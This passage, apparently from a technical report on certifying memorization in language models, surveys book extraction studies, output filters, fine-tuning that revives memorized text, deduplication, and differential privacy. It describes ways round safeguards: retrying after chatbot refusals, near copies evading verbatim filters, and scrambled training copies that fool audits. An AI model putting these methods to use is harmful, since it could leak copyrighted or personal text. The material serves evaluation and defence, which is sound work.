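The results also varied greatly between books. The researchers obtained more than 94 percent of each of four books from Claude, including two in copyright, but most of their experiments produced 10 percent or less. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* they obtained from Grok was about 3,700 words.

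GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first *Harry Potter* chapter, but the researchers extracted more from the books they tested when they started again from the opening of each chapter and retried after refusals. A certifier who saw only the first result might have wrongly concluded that the model had memorized little else. GPT-4.1 also sometimes refused a request and later accepted an identical one, so a run of refusals in one session may not predict the next. The researchers conclude that a refusal shows only that this procedure failed to get more text.

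These systems are old by the standards of late 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer in Anthropic's chat product by the end of November 2025, although the procedure still worked on some of the four systems that December. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the leading models of late 2026, so the public evidence doesn't show how much better newer safeguards may be.

### Clean outputs from a filtered system

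If a tester sees only what passes an output filter, a clean result is evidence about the system but not about the model's weights, because the tester cannot tell whether the model produced no copies or the filter caught them all.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty response with a filter notice that named a book, such as *Twilight* or *The Hunger Games*, and the position of the match. The filter kept the text from the user, but the notice is evidence that the model had begun to generate it. A certifier making a claim about the weights should run the tests with the filter off, or at least count blocked outputs as failures.

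Filters also miss things. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built one that caught every exact match with its index. Before adding a token, it checked whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the index and, if so, chose a different one. The index was a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes flags new text by mistake but never misses a stored sequence. For 800 gigabytes of training data, an index of the repeated sequences took 1.6 gigabytes.

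The filter reduced copying in models of the GPT-Neo family, but near copies still got through because changing one token in ten was enough to get past it. Some outputs differed from the original only in spelling, punctuation or spacing, or had "&" in place of "and". The near copy of the ferryman sentence given earlier would also pass a filter that blocks runs of ten words, since its longest matching run is eight words.

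Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in GitHub Copilot, a commercial code assistant. Its optional filter blocked matches of about 150 characters but let through memorized code with small errors, different capitalization or different spacing, even when nobody had tried to evade it.

They also measured how much an exact-match filter could miss. In tests without a filter, counting near copies as much as doubled the number of memorized passages. They warned that their similarity score could count too many or too few passages, but the more recent tests of OLMo 2 also suggest that exact matching misses near copies. A looser filter would catch more near copies, but it would also block more lawful quotations and stock phrases.

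### Memorized text that returns after fine-tuning

The further training that turns a language model into a chatbot can make an extraction test find nothing without removing the text from the weights. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 81 copyrighted books. Before they changed the model, no output matched more than 26 consecutive words. Researchers usually require a match of about 37 words to count it as extraction, so GPT-4o passed by that standard.

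The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on other books and repeated the test. Some outputs now matched more than 460 words in a row from a tested book. The fine-tuning data did not include the tested books, so matches of that length must have come from the original training.

Cooper accepts these long runs as genuine, despite rejecting the study's coverage figures. Cooper also thinks fine-tuning could very plausibly reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorization in leading models.

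Fine-tuning revealed a great deal of a few books but little of most. For Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, runs of at least 50 words from GPT-4o covered 68.9 percent of the book. But when the researchers tested books by authors who were not in the fine-tuning data, more than three-quarters of the words counted as covered came from runs of five to nine words. Runs of at least 50 words covered only about 3 percent of the average book.

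The most useful evidence for developers who publish weights comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released it both before and after chat training. Liu and colleagues compared three versions:

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage, counting five-word matches |
|---|---|
| Before chat training | Up to 92.0% |
| After chat training | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on novels | 49.7% to 80.3% |

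Five-word matches inflate all three figures. The last may be inflated further, because Cooper suggests that training on real novels could make a model better at predicting a novelist's wording from a summary. But the version before chat training also produced a run of 2,680 words, which no model could guess. Chat training evidently suppressed much of the memorized text without erasing it.

The fine-tuning data need not be obviously related to the protected book. When the researchers tested Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on modern ones. Machine-written stories had much less effect on GPT-4o, whose longest match stayed at 18 words, but Cooper points out that Gemini and DeepSeek produced matches of 64 and 90 words after training on the same stories. A developer therefore can't assume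 that a clean test result will still hold after a customer fine-tunes the model on harmless data.

Cooper estimates that fine-tuning GPT-4o cost about $300, while generating all the outputs cost at least $11,500. This is an expensive way to obtain a whole novel, but $300 would do little to deter someone who wants a few particular passages.

A company that keeps its weights private can refuse to let customers fine-tune the model, or it can test and filter the fine-tuned versions. It loses both options once it publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model further without telling the company. A certificate for published weights should therefore include tests of the model before chat training, even if the company releases only the chatbot. It should also include tests of several fine-tuned versions and describe how they were made. Clean results would cover those versions and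 would be only indirect evidence about fine-tuning that nobody has tried.

### Resistance to stated attacks

Developers can fairly reply that security testing in other fields doesn't rule out every attack either. Manufacturers sell safes rated to resist specified tools for 15 or 30 minutes. These ratings are useful to buyers and insurers, who understand that a safe can still be opened. Similarly, a certificate that a model resisted specified attacks can be valuable even though other attacks might succeed.

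American copyright law may not require more than this. If courts adopt the test that Lemley and Cooper predict, a model that yields a book only after elaborate effort will probably not count as a copy of it. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in the OpenAI litigation, argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by what the model outputs under realistic conditions. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported in November that the judge had not yet taken up fair use.

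The Google Books case is also a precedent for accepting adequate security. Authors objected that hackers might steal the scanned books, but the court found Google's security impressive and the risk they described hypothetical. Liu and colleagues, who recount the case, add that the court would have weighed poor security against Google. They also warn that protection good enough for one ruling may become inadequate as attacks improve.

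The reply is persuasive for claims about a system but less so for claims about weights, especially in Munich, where the court treated the weights themselves as a reproduction. The comparison with safes is also limited, because a burglar who learns to open one model of safe still has to break into each building, whereas a successful prompt is easy to copy. And a safe's rating follows a published standard, while AI developers mostly choose their own attacks and can choose weak ones.

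These differences are reasons to have outsiders choose the attacks and to word the claim narrowly. The developer with 10,000 clean outputs could certify, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 0.03 percent of outputs contain a match of at least 50 tokens with the listed works. The claim would cover only prompts drawn from the same source and the version and settings tested, so it would remain true even if somebody later extracted one of the works with a different kind of prompt.

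## Removing duplicates and excluding works before training

Before training, a developer can remove extra copies of a text from the training data or leave a work out entirely. Both measures reduce how much training text a model reproduces, but neither sets an upper limit, mainly because search software misses altered copies and a model can learn the text from those.

### How software finds duplicates

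C4, a collection of 360 million web documents for training language models, contained the same 61-word advertisement for wedding designs 61,036 times, even after its makers had tried to remove repeated paragraphs. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reported this example and adapted two search methods that are now common. Both methods avoid comparing every document with every other, which would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons for C4.

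For exact matches, the software builds a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given point to the end of a text. The word "banana" has six suffixes, and sorting them alphabetically gives this list:

| Suffix | Starts at letter |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

Sorting a text's suffixes alphabetically puts those that begin the same way next to each other. In "banana", the suffixes "ana" and "anana" are neighbours, which shows that "ana" occurs twice, starting at the second and fourth letters. For a training collection, the software joins all the documents into one long sequence, sorts its suffixes and reads down the list once. Wherever two neighbours share at least their first 50 tokens, it deletes one copy of the repeated passage.

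Exact matching misses copies with small changes. A method called MinHash looks for those by comparing sets of short word sequences. Take two invented news reports:

"The mill by the river burned down on Sunday night after a lamp fell in the loft."

"The mill by the river burned down on Monday night after a lamp fell in the loft."

Each report has 17 words, and therefore 13 runs of five consecutive words. The changed word falls in five of those runs, so the reports share eight of their 18 distinct runs. Their Jaccard index is the number of shared runs divided by the number of distinct runs, which is 8/18, or about 0.44.

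MinHash estimates this index without comparing whole documents. It gives every run a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest number in each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard index, s. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 such numbers per document. In effect, these form 450 groups of 20, and two documents are a possible match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group. The chance of that is

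1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

| Jaccard index | Chance of a possible match |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | More than 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% |
| 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% |

The software then compares the possible matches in full and treats a pair as duplicates if their edit similarity is above 0.8.

The mill reports would almost certainly go undetected, because one change affects a large share of such a short text. Long documents can also go undetected. Suppose someone changes every twentieth word of a chapter. A quarter of its five-word runs change, the index falls to 0.6, and the chance of its being flagged as a possible match is 1.6 percent, even though 95 percent of the words are the same. The longest unbroken match is 19 words, which is normally too short for the 50-token rule. A developer could run both methods correctly and still train on this copy.

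### Repetition and regurgitation

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each: one on the original C4 dataset, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated 50-token passages. Each model then wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. Passages of at least 50 tokens copied from C4 made up 1.9 percent of the tokens written by the first model, 0.19 percent for the second, and 0.14 percent for the third. Removing duplicates did not make the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

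A tenfold reduction still leaves a lot of copying. The texts were up to 512 tokens long, so the copied 0.14 percent of the output could be about 70,000 tokens.

Copying falls so sharply because the number of times a model reproduces a passage grows much faster than the number of copies in its training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that a passage with ten copies appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a passage with one. They also compared two of the models from the earlier study and found that the one trained without repeated passages produced about one-twentieth as much training text.

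Even after duplicates are removed, training usually involves more than one pass over at least some of the data. In one small model, Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the expected copying, regardless of the number of duplicates. A certificate that reports one copy of each text in the data should therefore also report how many times the model trained on each text.

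These experiments are old and used small models, and text generated without a prompt is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could extract. When Lee and colleagues prompted their models with the first 32 tokens of training documents, even the models trained on deduplicated data copied more from documents that originally had duplicates than from unique ones, probably because some copies had survived deduplication. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, which tested the same family of models, suggests that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text must be imperfect, partly because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a duplicate.

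### Texts inserted a known number of times

Text that appears thousands of times on the web is often formulaic, like a licence or an advertisement. A model might reproduce it because it is predictable, and the repetition might matter less than it seems. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of predictability and repetition by planting texts in the training data.

They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into this text, choosing at random whether each one appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some of the smaller sets used fewer of these levels. To keep the counts accurate, they also deleted 7,540 web documents that already matched the inserted texts. For comparison, they trained matching models without the insertions.

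One test measures whether the model gives away which texts it trained on. Take one inserted passage and one that the researchers left out. A membership inference method scores both, and a good method gives the inserted passage the higher score. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. For the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, the best of four methods achieved these results:

| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies |
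|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 57% |
| 4 | 62% | 69% |
| 16 | 81% | 90% |
| 64 | More than 99% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% |

Because the experiment randomly assigned how often each text appeared, it provides much stronger evidence than earlier studies that repetition itself causes memorization. When popular and obscure books were inserted the same number of times, the 1-billion-parameter models memorized them equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter models showed only a slight difference. Famous books are therefore probably so easy to extract mostly because the web contains more copies of them, although larger models could behave differently.

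The table shows no safe number of copies, because the effect of repetition depends on the model, the amount of training data and the test. The 8-billion-parameter model memorized texts from fewer copies than the smaller one. The same number of copies had less effect in 500 billion tokens of training data than in 100 billion. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably changed one model's probabilities, but a test for exact copying detected nothing until there were 16. For some test questions, a single appearance raised the model's accuracy.

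Recovery also depends on what the attacker already knows. With 16 copies of a biography in the data, attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens recovered missing details almost perfectly when the prompt supplied most of the others, but did much worse when it supplied only a name. Wei and colleagues describe all their measurements as lower bounds on what the models had memorized.

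### Memory assembled from altered copies

The chapter with every twentieth word changed matters because a model can learn a text from altered copies as well as exact ones. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much altered copies contribute to this learning in *The mosaic memory of large language models*.

The researchers generated 200 passages of 100 tokens each and tossed a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data. They inserted ten versions of each chosen passage, the original and nine altered copies, into a collection of public-domain books. They continued training existing models on these books, then used membership inference to measure how strongly the models had memorized the originals. They repeated the experiment with only exact copies to find how many would produce the same membership inference score. If nine altered copies had the same effect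 as 5.4 exact ones, for instance, each would be worth 0.6 of an exact copy.

| Alteration to a 100-token passage | Worth of each altered copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 15 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.13 to 0.19 |
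| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The ranges cover four models from different developers, each with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. The other rows come from one of them, GPT-Neo 1.3B. A copy with one word in twenty changed has fewer alterations than the passages with 10 tokens replaced, so it would probably be worth more than 0.6 of an exact copy. Both standard search methods would probably miss it.

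Near copies are common. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a training collection of 627 billion tokens from which its makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They picked 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each. On average, each passage also had about 4,000 near copies that differed from it by at most 14 edits per 100 tokens. Pages about French towns, for example, followed one template and differed only in the name and a few details.

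Removing repeated 50-token passages would delete many of these near copies but leave about 2,500 per passage that are within 20 edits of it. At more than 0.3 of an exact copy each, they would be equivalent to at least 750 exact copies if their effects simply add up. This is a rough estimate because the experiments used only ten copies at a time. The researchers also deliberately chose heavily repeated passages and estimated the totals from 5 percent of the collection. Most text will have far fewer near copies, but a model is most likely to reproduce the heavily repeated passages.

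The table also suggests that the models learned a passage's wording more from copies that shared its words than from copies that shared its meaning. Copies with 15 tokens replaced at random no longer made sense, yet they taught the models more of the original wording than any paraphrase did. The GPT-4o paraphrases kept about 73 of the original 100 tokens, which probably explains most of their effect.

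Paraphrases are more dangerous for personal data. Wei and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of the biographies and could still extract the personal details. When the attacker had only a name and the details had appeared many times, they were easier to extract from the 8-billion-parameter model after training on paraphrases than after training on exact copies. Removing reworded news reports could therefore do a lot to protect a person whose address appears in all of them, though it may do little to protect the reports' phrasing.

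### Completing text after its removal

Deduplication normally leaves one copy of everything. Exclusion goes further and deletes them all. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested it directly:

1. They trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each case in which it produced the next 25 exactly.
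3. They deleted every exact copy of those 50-token passages from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the test.

The model with 1.6 billion parameters had completed 151,598 passages. After the deletions, the new model still completed up to 40 percent of them, or about 60,000. The strictest filter deleted any text that shared a run of five tokens with one of the passages, and a model trained after this filtering still completed about 1 percent of them, or about 1,500.

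The researchers searched the original data for text similar to a random selection of the surviving passages and found near copies of every one, so these results don't show that models reinvent lost texts. After stricter filtering, more of the completions were predictable sequences, such as counting in Roman numerals, which fall within the baseline. Passages learned from near copies fall outside it, because the model has in effect trained on the protected text in another form.

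The 40 percent figure is probably too high for novels or news articles. Licences and other boilerplate have many near copies, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment's design with a different model, notes that licences were especially common among the memorized passages it found. The continuations were also only 25 tokens long, half the usual length. But the result does show that a model can complete a passage even when an exact search finds no copies of it in the training data.

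A dishonest developer could evade a check that looks for long runs of text shared with a protected work. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues took recent texts, including part of a New York Times article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 scrambled versions of each. One method replaced about half the tokens with random ones, at different positions in each version. No version shared a long run with the original, but after fine-tuning on the scrambled versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete one of the texts word for word. Randomly changing the case of letters also worked well, because it changes how the software divides words into tokens. Splitting a text into short pieces mostly failed. An auditor should therefore ask to search the training data rather than rely on the developer's own report of how many runs it shares with a protected work.

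### Copies inside other documents

Even an honest and thorough search for duplicate documents leaves parts of a work behind. For example, a 1,000-word review that quotes a 100-word passage from an 80,000-word novel shares 96 five-word runs with it, out of about 81,000 distinct runs in the two documents combined. Their Jaccard index is roughly 0.001, so MinHash would never link them. A search for repeated 50-token passages would find the quotation if the novel was also in the data. But if the developer has already deleted the novel, the quotation may be the only remaining copy of that passage, in which case a search for duplicates would not remove it.

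Short quotations are even harder to remove. Hundreds of reviews may quote the same 30-word opening, which is often under 50 tokens, so the rule for repeated passages will leave every copy in place. Kandpal and colleagues found millions of 400-character passages that occurred at least ten times in collections whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. Poe's poem in a Suzanne Collins novel and the famous speeches in Coates's book, discussed earlier, are similar cases.

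A translation shares almost none of the original's wording, so neither search method would connect the two. Judging by the results on paraphrases, training on a French edition should do little to make a model memorize the English text. The model can still memorize the French text, which the author's copyright usually also covers. A developer who promises to exclude a work has to say whether that includes its translations and, if it does, search for each one separately.

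To exclude a work, the developer therefore needs a reference copy of every edition and has to search the whole collection for passages from it, including altered ones. The developer also has to decide how much else to delete. A five-token rule would remove ordinary phrases from millions of unrelated pages, and Shilov and colleagues expect that even a 20-token rule would have significant drawbacks. Lee and colleagues point out that lines crediting an author often recur across documents, so deleting repeated text may leave a passage in the data without its attribution.

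### Training that makes recall harder

Developers can also change the training itself. Ordinary training adds up the loss on every token, which rewards the model for predicting the entire passage. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) proposes leaving some tokens out of that sum:

L = −(1/|G|) Σᵢ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here Gᵢ is 1 if token i counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still uses an omitted token as context for later ones, but training never rewards it for predicting that token. The preceding tokens determine which tokens are omitted, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps, and the model has to guess at each one when it reproduces the passage.

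The paper illustrates the effect with a 16-token passage, whose extraction probability falls from 98.41 to 75.26 percent. Those figures fit a model that gives memorized tokens a probability of 0.999 and omitted ones 0.95, if a third of the tokens are omitted. For a 50-token passage, the same assumptions give an extraction probability of 95 percent with ordinary training and 41 percent with the new method, so a few attempts could still extract it. If the omitted tokens were hard to guess, with a probability of 0.1 each, the extraction probability would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The protection therefore depends on how predictable the text is, which nobody controls.

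*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the method on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, leaving out only 2 percent of tokens. The models received 50 tokens from a book and had to produce the next 500. The score, Rouge-L, measures how much of the text reappears in the right order, with 1 for a perfect copy. After 128 exposures, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while models trained with the omissions stayed below 0.4. The omissions seem to do little harm to general ability, since models trained with them did about as well as ordinary ones on general benchmarks.

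A low score over 500 tokens does not rule out extraction in shorter pieces. If 2 percent of tokens are omitted, a 50-token continuation contains about one of them. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.999, the extraction probability is about 9.5 percent, nearly a hundred times the threshold in the 200-book study. A certifier should run the window test on such a model before relying on the method.

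Near copies weaken the method further. A changed word can alter which of the following tokens the software omits, so one version of a passage can supply tokens omitted from another. The fine-tuning experiments with randomly replaced tokens work in much the same way, and Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues present them as a counterexample to the method. A developer who uses it still has to remove near copies.

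The order of the training data also affects memorization. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the final model did not appear to have memorized them, but when they inserted them only during the last quarter, it memorized more than usual. They recommend putting sensitive material early and training on more data overall. They tested timing only on 1-billion-parameter models, and fine-tuning can bring back text that ordinary tests no longer find, so the apparent forgetting needs checking.

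Removing works after training is a poor alternative. The same team tried three unlearning methods on passages that had 256 copies in the training data. Each method either left the model better at recalling the passages than a model that had never seen them, or damaged its memory of similar texts that the researchers wanted to keep.

### What a developer can certify about its data

A developer can certify what it searched for and deleted. A useful record lists the protected works and editions, the search methods and their thresholds, the number of matches, how the developer handled quotations, and the number of passes over the remaining data. An auditor with access to the data can check all of this. The record supports a statement such as "we deleted every passage of at least 50 tokens that matched these 5,000 books", but not "the model contains nothing from these books".

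The developer can also report a lower extraction rate, but this requires training a second model on the unfiltered data for comparison, which is affordable only at a small scale. A twentyfold reduction in a small model may not carry over to a large one, since larger models memorize text that appears fewer times in the training data.

A documented search is good evidence of the safeguards in the EU's code of practice, but it would not be a defence under the Munich rulings if the model had still memorized a lyric. To make a stronger claim about exclusion, a developer needs a "golden dataset", in which it knows every work that each item derives from. Any duplicates that remain also weaken the guarantees of differential privacy, which usually protect one document at a time. Excluding a dangerous subject is even harder than excluding a book, because the same facts can appear in any wording.

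## Bounding reconstruction with differential privacy

Removing duplicates makes copying rarer, but a developer has to test the finished model to learn how much rarer. Differential privacy (DP), applied during training, limits the chance of reconstructing any one protected unit, whatever the attack. In large language models, the protected unit is usually a short piece of text, and the limit weakens quickly when the same text appears in several units.

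### What ε and δ mean

Imagine training a model on a dataset D, and then again on D′, which is the same except that one unit is missing. The training procedure M uses random noise, so each dataset could lead to many different models. Let S be any set of possible models, such as all those that would give out a certain shopkeeper's address. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S,

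P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Adding or removing one unit can therefore raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small constant δ.

The factor e^ε is about 2.7 when ε is 1, 7.4 when ε is 2, and 22,000 when ε is 10. Suppose one in a million models trained without a newspaper article would output the address. If ε is 2, at most about 7.4 in a million models trained with the article would output it.

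The allowance δ covers rare failures. A procedure that published each training record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so δ has to be tiny when there are many records. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, recommend an ε of about 1 and a δ no larger than one divided by the number of records for hiding whether a record was in the training data, which is harder than preventing its reconstruction.

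Nothing people later do to the model can weaken the DP guarantee unless they reintroduce the protected text. It therefore covers unlimited prompting, direct analysis of the weights, and fine-tuning on other books, which brought back memorized text in GPT-4o. This makes DP especially useful to developers who publish their weights.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In ordinary training, each text produces a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust every weight to make that text more probable. DP-SGD changes what happens to the gradients:

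1. Choose a random batch by including each protected unit with a fixed probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every unit in the batch.
3. If a gradient is longer than a limit C, shorten it to length C.
4. Add up the gradients, then add random noise to every number in the total. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.
5. Adjust the weights using the noisy total, and repeat for T steps.

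For example, a model with two weights might produce the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5. If C is 1, clipping turns it into (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but is a fifth as long. Clipping ensures that no unit can move the weights far in one step, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether a given unit was included.

Software called a privacy accountant then works out ε for the whole run. Hayes and colleagues give a rough formula:

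ε ≈ q√(T log(1/δ)) / σ

More noise lowers ε but makes learning harder. Longer training and more frequent use of each unit raise ε. Larger batches help because the same noise is added to the sum of many more gradients, but they require more computation. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) recommends training a much smaller model, with much larger batches, than one would without DP.

The guarantee covers only data that the developer processes with differential privacy (DP). Many developers apply DP only when they fine-tune a model on customer records. This protects the customers but not the people who wrote the web pages and books in the original training data.

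### From ε to a limit on reconstruction

A certificate needs a limit on Pₙ(u), the chance that n attempts produce the protected text u. The definition supplies one almost directly:

Pₙ(u) ≤ e^ε × Bₙ(u) + δ

Here Bₙ(u) is the baseline, the chance of the same result from a model trained without u, and δ is a parameter of the privacy guarantee. In the earlier claim, δ was the highest acceptable probability, which is called τ below.

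The baseline depends on what the attacker already knows. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, assume the worst, an attacker who knows the whole training set except for one record. They define κ as the chance that this attacker's best guess at the missing record would be right without access to the model. The limit then follows in four steps:

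1. Take any attack that examines a model and names one text. For each possible text z, let S_z be the set of models for which the attack names z.
2. By the definition of DP, the chance that training on z produces a model in S_z is at most e^ε times the chance that training without z does, plus δ.
3. A model trained without z reveals nothing new about it, so the attack is only guessing. Averaged over all the texts that z might be, its chance of being right is at most κ.
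4. Averaging the inequality in step 2 over the same texts gives

chance of reconstruction ≤ e^ε κ + δ

If near copies count as successes, κ has to include the chance of guessing a near copy.

Suppose an attacker wants the shopkeeper's address and has narrowed it down to a million equally likely ones. With an ε of 2 and a negligible δ, the attacker's chance of success is at most 7.4 in a million. If the attacker already knows the street, which has 200 houses, κ is 0.5 percent and the limit is 3.7 percent. With an ε of 5, the limit for the known street rises to 74 percent.

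*Memorization Is Not Extraction* extends this to an attacker who can send any number of prompts, each depending on earlier answers, and then submits a list of m guesses. Only the length of the list affects the limit. For the million addresses, a list of 1,000 guesses raises κ to 0.1 percent, which raises the limit to 0.74 percent when ε is 2.

The limit applies to the chance of reconstruction averaged over the random noise in training, but a developer releases one particular model, for which the chance could be higher. A very low limit makes it unlikely that the released model has a high chance of reconstruction. If the average chance is at most one in a billion, there is at most a one in a million chance that the text can be reconstructed from the released model with a probability above 0.1 percent.

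### Calculating a tighter limit

The formula e^ε κ + δ is simple but often greatly overestimates an attack's chance of success. Hayes and colleagues calculate a tighter limit directly from the settings of DP-SGD. In effect, they simulate the noisy gradients of many training runs without the target and select the fraction κ of the results that look most as if the target had been included. They then calculate how probable those results are when the target is included, which is the upper limit on any attack's probability of success.

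They also built an attack to see how close anyone could get to the limit. The attacker sees the noisy gradients from every step, knows all the other training data, and has a shortlist of ten images, one of which is the target. The attack computes the gradients that each candidate would have produced and picks the image whose gradients line up best with the noisy ones. When they fine-tuned an image classifier, this attack came very close to the calculated limit.

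Models trained with the same ε can have quite different reconstruction risks. Hayes and colleagues trained models for 100 steps with an ε of 4 and a δ of 10⁻⁵, adjusting the noise to keep these values fixed. With ten candidates, κ is 10 percent, and the simple formula e^ε κ gives about 5.5. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the formula sets no limit on the risk.

| Share of the data used in each step | Calculated limit | Success of the attack |
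|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 20% | About 15% |
| 99% | About 35% | About 32% |

Two developers could therefore both truthfully claim an ε of 4 even though one's model leaks nearly twice as much as the other's. A certificate should include the noise level, the sampling probability and the number of steps as well as ε, so that others can calculate the tighter limit.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 and described it as the largest open model trained with DP from the start. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives these details:

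| | |
|---|---|
| Size | 1 billion parameters |
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens, mostly English |
| ε | At most 2.0 |
| δ | At most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Protected unit | A sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Average batch | 517,989 sequences |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Noise level σ | About 0.61 |

The data would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so training used each one roughly four times on average. Multiplying δ by the number of sequences gives about 1.4, slightly more than the recommended maximum of 1. This probably matters little in practice, because DP-SGD adds normally distributed noise, which does not fail by publishing a whole record. The guarantee also excludes the tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens), which Google had built earlier without DP.

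VaultGemma still appears to be the largest model trained with differential privacy (DP) from the start. Amer Sinha, one of its developers, still used it as the example of DP at production scale in a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

**The cost in capability.** Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which has the same size but was trained without DP, and with GPT-2, a model from 2019:

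| Model | School science (ARC-E) | Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | Factual questions (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8% | 39.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3% | 61.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1% | 47.9% | 6.0% |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Some of this gap may exist because VaultGemma uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2.

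*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the same three models on FactScore, which measures the share of a text's factual claims that a reference source supports. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5 percent, Gemma 3 1B 50.4 percent and GPT-2 39.1 percent. The loss of factual knowledge is partly a result of the privacy protection itself. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not retain a fact that appears in only one training sequence. This applies to useful facts as well as private ones.

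Google ran the standard prefix test for memorization on about a million training passages. It found no exact copies and no near copies (continuations within an edit distance of 10 percent). Every earlier Gemma model had produced some. By the rule of three, fewer than about three in a million such passages are extractable by this test.

But a random sample consists mostly of passages that occur rarely. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of about 14,500 passages exactly, compared with 10.7 percent for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8 percent.

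Diwan and colleagues could not check whether these passages were in Google's training data and did not compare the results with unseen text, so some of the 7.6 percent may be predictable text rather than memorized text. But one completion was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of random-looking characters that no model could predict, so VaultGemma had evidently memorized at least that passage. This doesn't contradict Google's guarantee, which protects each sequence separately and becomes much weaker for text repeated across sequences.

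### Text that appears in several sequences

Suppose that the same text appears in two sequences. Let P₂ be the chance of reconstructing it when training includes both, P₁ when it includes one, and P₀ when it includes neither. Applying the definition of DP once for each sequence gives

P₂ ≤ e^ε P₁ + δ ≤ e^ε (e^ε P₀ + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) P₀ + (1 + e^ε) δ

Repeating the argument for k sequences gives a rule known as group privacy:

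Pₖ ≤ e^(kε) P₀ + δ (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Both terms grow exponentially with k. The table below uses VaultGemma's values, with ε at 2 and δ at 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰:

| Sequences containing the text | Multiplier on the baseline | Summed δ term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.00000001% |
| 5 | 22,000 | 0.00004% |
| 10 | 490 million | 0.8% |
| 11 | 3.6 billion | 6% |
| 12 | 26 billion | 46% |
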